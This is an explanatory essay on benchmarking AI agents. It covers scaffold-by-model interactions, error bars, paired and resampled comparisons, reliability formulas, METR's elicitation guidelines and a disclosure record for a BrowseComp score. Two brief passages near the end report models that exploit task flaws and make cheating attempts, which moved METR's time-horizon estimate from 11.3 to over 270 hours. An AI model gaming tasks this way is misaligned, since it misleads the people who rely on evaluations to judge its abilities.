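Even if no answers have leaked, two scores can show which model is better only once the tester has defined "better". A researcher may want to know which model does better with the same tools and instructions. A company building its own search agent may care more about what each model could do after a few weeks of tuning, and someone choosing a subscription only needs to compare finished products. These questions need different tests, and the same model may not do best on all of them.

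| Target | How to test | What can differ besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-scaffold score | Run every model in one scaffold, with the same search engine, budget and judge | Nothing |
| Tuned score | Spend the same effort improving each model's setup on practice questions, then test on new ones | Prompts, tools and scaffold |
| Product score | Run each product as its maker sells it, on the same questions in the same week | Everything except the questions and the judge |

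In a hypothetical example, Model A scores 50% in a plain loop and 70% with a planner, while Model B scores 55% and 60%. Model B scores higher if the plain loop is the standard scaffold, but Model A scores higher with tuned scaffolds, provided that tuning leads to the planner.

### Why a common scaffold may still be unfair

Zhu and colleagues argue for the standard-scaffold score. They compare it to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that any difference in results comes from the shape of the wing. They would fix the prompt structure, memory format, tool calling and judge for all models, and let each benchmark keep its own tasks and tools. The specification would have version numbers, and nobody would compare scores from different versions.

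The analogy's weak point is that air acts on both wings in the same way, while a scaffold may suit one model better than another because developers train their models on different tools and formats. Zhu and colleagues accept this for commercial scaffolds. They argue that running a competitor's model in Claude Code measures how well that model tolerates a setup designed for a different one. They recommend smolagents, Hugging Face's general-purpose scaffold, as a neutral alternative, but offer no evidence that it suits all models equally.

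They also suggest that scores from different scaffolds are directly comparable if the scaffolds share an inference interface, a way of calling tools and a memory format. That seems optimistic, because Starace's two structured scaffolds shared their tools and testing software, yet Haiku 4.5 scored about 25 points lower in one than in the other. However, those scaffolds passed information between steps differently, so they may not meet all three conditions.

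Finding out whether a ranking from a common scaffold holds elsewhere takes at least one more scaffold.

### Every model in every scaffold

In a crossed design, the tester runs every model in every scaffold on the same questions. The smallest version has two models and two scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that scaffolds often matter more than models, recommend holding the task order, execution environment, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules constant across all four combinations. The design can be inexpensive, since they put the total cost of their own grid of three models and three scaffolds, on 100 coding tasks, at about $216.

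A logistic model can separate the effects in such a grid. Let $p_{qms}$ be the probability that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ answers question $q$ correctly. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{qms}}{1-p_{qms}} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} - d_q.$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which, unlike a probability, can take any value. On the right, $\mu$ is the overall level, $\alpha_m$ is the model's average advantage, $\beta_s$ is the scaffold's average advantage and $d_q$ is the question's difficulty. The interaction, $\gamma_{ms}$, is the extra gain or loss when model $m$ runs in scaffold $s$. The $\alpha$ values sum to zero, as do the $\beta$ values, and the $\gamma$ values sum to zero for each model and for each scaffold.

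If every $\gamma_{ms}$ is zero, the models rank in the same order under every scaffold. If some are large, the order can depend on the scaffold, as it did for Models A and B.

Starace fitted a model of this kind to the GAIA runs, with and without the interaction between scaffold and language model. Three scaffolds and five language models give $2 \times 4 = 8$ independent interaction terms, so the interaction is significant at the 5% level if it improves the fit by more than 15.5. The improvement was between 81 and 123, depending on how Starace treated the failed runs. The test is probably somewhat overconfident, because the statistical model gives each question the same difficulty for every language model. A question can be hard for Opus and easy for Gemini, so three attempts by the same language model resemble one another more than the formula assumes. The improvement is still far above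 the threshold, although part of it comes from the different tools in the ReAct loop.

### The interaction in four scores

The second factor in a crossed design can be any part of the configuration, including the budget. OpenRouter's BrowseComp runs with Perplexity's search engine are a two-by-two example.

| | 1 turn | 25 turns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 89.0% | +53.2 |
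| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 82.4% | +36.1 |
| Opus 5 minus Sol | −10.5 | +6.6 | +17.1 |

The interaction is the change in the gap between the models from one budget to the other, $6.6 - (-10.5) = 17.1$ points. Sol leads by about 2 points on average across the two budgets, but that average is far from the gap at either budget.

On the log-odds scale, the gap goes from −0.44 to +0.55, an interaction of 0.98. The extra turns multiply Opus 5's odds of a correct answer by 14.5 and Sol's by 5.4. Checking both scales is useful because an interaction in percentage points can reflect only a ceiling. A model that starts at 90% can't gain 20 points, however much a new scaffold helps it. A reversal in the ranking appears on both scales, because converting percentages to log-odds never changes which of two scores is higher.

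The interaction is also too large to be explained by chance. Even if each one-turn score came from only 100 questions, the 95% range for the interaction would be about 3 to 31 points.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

A different set of equally hard questions would have produced slightly different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measures this variation with the standard error. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is also used in the 95% margin for BrowseComp. A score of 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and its 95% range extends 6.9 points in each direction. If two models with such scores answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them is 5 points.

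When both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Suppose Model A gets 108 of 200 questions right and Model B gets 92, a gap of 8 points. If the tester treats the scores as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −2 to 18 points, so the gap could be chance. Suppose also that both models are right or both are wrong on 156 questions, while A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 14. The standard error of the paired difference is then 3.3 points, and the interval is about 1.6 to 14.4, which excludes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because it removes noise from questions that are hard for both models.

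The OpenRouter scores can't be paired cleanly. Opus 5's 573 questions at 25 turns and Sol's 632 add up to fewer than BrowseComp's 1,266, so the two models could in principle have had no questions in common.

### Repeated runs and resampling

Repeating the runs reduces the error that comes from randomness in a model's answers, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, $K$ runs per question multiply the variance by

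$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}.$$

Running each of the 200 questions four times instead of once halves the variance, which lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 2.5 points. More repeats could not lower it below 2.0. Running 800 different questions once each would take the same number of runs as the four repeats and give a standard error of 1.8, so new questions are a better use of the budget when they are available.

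Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, just to make its runs agree. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested, and can turn a question the model usually gets right into one it always gets right, which increases the variation between questions.

Treating four answers to each of 200 questions as 800 independent results is a common mistake, which would give an error of 1.8 points instead of 2.5. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

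Resampling by question avoids this mistake. A program draws a sample of 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each question drawn, it includes all the attempts by both models. It calculates the gap between the models, repeats the process for thousands of samples, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. Starace used 5,000 samples and applied each one to all three scaffolds, which keeps the comparison between scaffolds paired as well.

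With five models there are ten possible pairs, and one may look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this across all pairs and estimates how many questions a test needs. By the usual formula, detecting a 5-point gap between models scoring near 50%, with 80% probability, takes about 1,570 questions per model, or about 785 if the models answer the same questions and their results correlate at 0.5. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes twice as many, because it combines the errors of four scores. Many of the studies that report interactions used 200 questions or fewer, so they could detect only large interactions.

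### Why more questions can't replace more scaffolds

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far a leaderboard's ranking would hold up under new conditions. They extended the logistic model so that a question can be harder for some models, or in some scaffolds, than for others. With $n_q$ questions and $n_s$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

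$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MQ}^2}{n_q} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_q n_s}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across questions and scaffolds, $\sigma_{MQ}^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ are the variances of the model-question and model-scaffold interactions, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the residual variance. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only consistent differences between the models.

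Adding questions shrinks every error term except $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_s$. If the model-scaffold interaction variance, $\sigma_{MS}^2$, is as large as the variance between models, a test in one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many questions it uses. Testing in four scaffolds raises that limit to 0.8.

Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, so the leaderboard ranks complete systems well. For the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The lowest value was for Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, where an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks would not have raised reliability by more than 0.10 on any of the benchmarks.

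These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two scaffolds agree, and for Online-Mind2Web the 95% range for that figure runs from almost 0 to 0.58. The values also depend on which models are compared. The formula's practical implication still seems sound. A tester with 1,000 questions and one scaffold should probably spend any extra money on another scaffold.

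### Tuning effort and the elicitation gap

To produce a tuned score, the tester tries to close the elicitation gap, which can be large. In a study by Pimpale and colleagues that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of coding tasks with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for this work. The tester improves the setup on practice tasks, then runs a separate test set, and sorts failures into three types. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks, so the tester should fix them even on the test set. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning, have no obvious fix, so the tester should try to reduce them on the practice tasks but count any that remain. Trade-offs are failures whose fix would cause trouble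 on other tasks, and the tester may treat them as either spurious or real.

METR lists giving up with most of the token budget left as a spurious failure, and struggling to use information from earlier in the context as a real limitation. Fixing spurious failures suits METR's aim of estimating risk, because a score that is too low is more dangerous for that purpose than one that is too high. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested.

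A fair comparison also needs equal effort in tuning the scaffold for each model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of how long a task AI models can complete, and less on the others. A useful account of this effort would give the working hours, the number of setups tried, the practice questions and the money spent on runs.

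The practice questions must stay separate from the test questions. Suppose a tester tries five equally good setups on the same 200 test questions and reports the best one. If each setup scores near 50% and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, luck alone would make the winner look about 3 percentage points better than it is.

### What METR and Artificial Analysis do now

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process close to the 2024 guidelines. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small practice set, then runs each test task six times independently. It uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs that exploited a flaw in the task, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. About 1,000 runs should take a day, but breakdowns and reviews extend the work to at least one or two weeks.

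In February, METR (2026) tested whether models do better in their developer's own scaffold. Its tasks are mostly in software, so the results may not carry over to web research. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a ReAct loop in 50.7% of resampled results, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. Triframe has several copies of the model propose each action and others pick the best. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Because METR chooses a scaffold for each model, its figures are tuned scores, and a shared scaffold might give a different gap between the models.

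Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes one method for all the models in its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of tasks and repeats, the scoring method and the weight for each of the nine evaluations in version 5.0. The index doesn't include BrowseComp, GAIA or WideSearch, but its design involves the same trade-offs. One evaluation runs 3,000 questions once each, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs 66 tasks three times each. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, a score of 50% on those 66 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. A small gap between two models on Terminal-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one is better, although the average over all nine evaluations should be steadier.

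### A disclosure record for one score

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card", which lists a scaffold's settings under seven headings, including tools, context, retries and output checks. They designed it around coding agents, and it has no entry for the search engine, the date or the judge, all of which should be reported with a web research score. This record covers Opus 5's 89.0% on BrowseComp, using OpenRouter's leaderboard page and Patel's account of the method.

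| Field | Published | Still needed to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 89.0%, 95% range 86.2% to 91.3% | Number of runs per question |
| Questions | 573 of 1,266 | Which ones, and how OpenRouter chose them |
| Model version | Claude Opus 5, high reasoning effort | Confirmation that the name refers to one fixed version |
| Prompts | Asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level | Full wording, including the tool description |
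| Tools | Search only; ten excerpts per search; no page opening or code | – |
| Search engine | Perplexity, default settings | What the defaults were that day |
| Date | On the leaderboard by 11 August 2026 | Start and end of the run |
| Budget | 25 turns | Any limit on tokens |
| Context rule | Not stated | What happens when the window fills |
| Judge | GPT-4.1 at temperature 0; right or wrong only | Agreement with human graders |
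| Blocked sites | None listed | Whether any search could return the answer key |
| Failed runs | Score zero, as do refusals and empty answers | How many, and whether OpenRouter retried them |
| Cost | $0.99 per question, including grading | – |

OpenRouter discloses more than most, and its test program is open source, so a determined reader could probably fill in some of the gaps. The entry for blocked sites matters more than OpenRouter suggests, because a remembered or leaked answer would still earn full credit. OpenRouter argues that memorization is of little use because the questions require live search.

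How failed runs are scored can greatly change a result. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement.

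The rule matters less on BrowseComp, but it can still change the score. An 89.0% score on 573 questions is 510 correct answers. If technical faults caused 29 of the wrong answers, about 5% of all questions, excluding those 29 questions would raise the score to nearly 94%.
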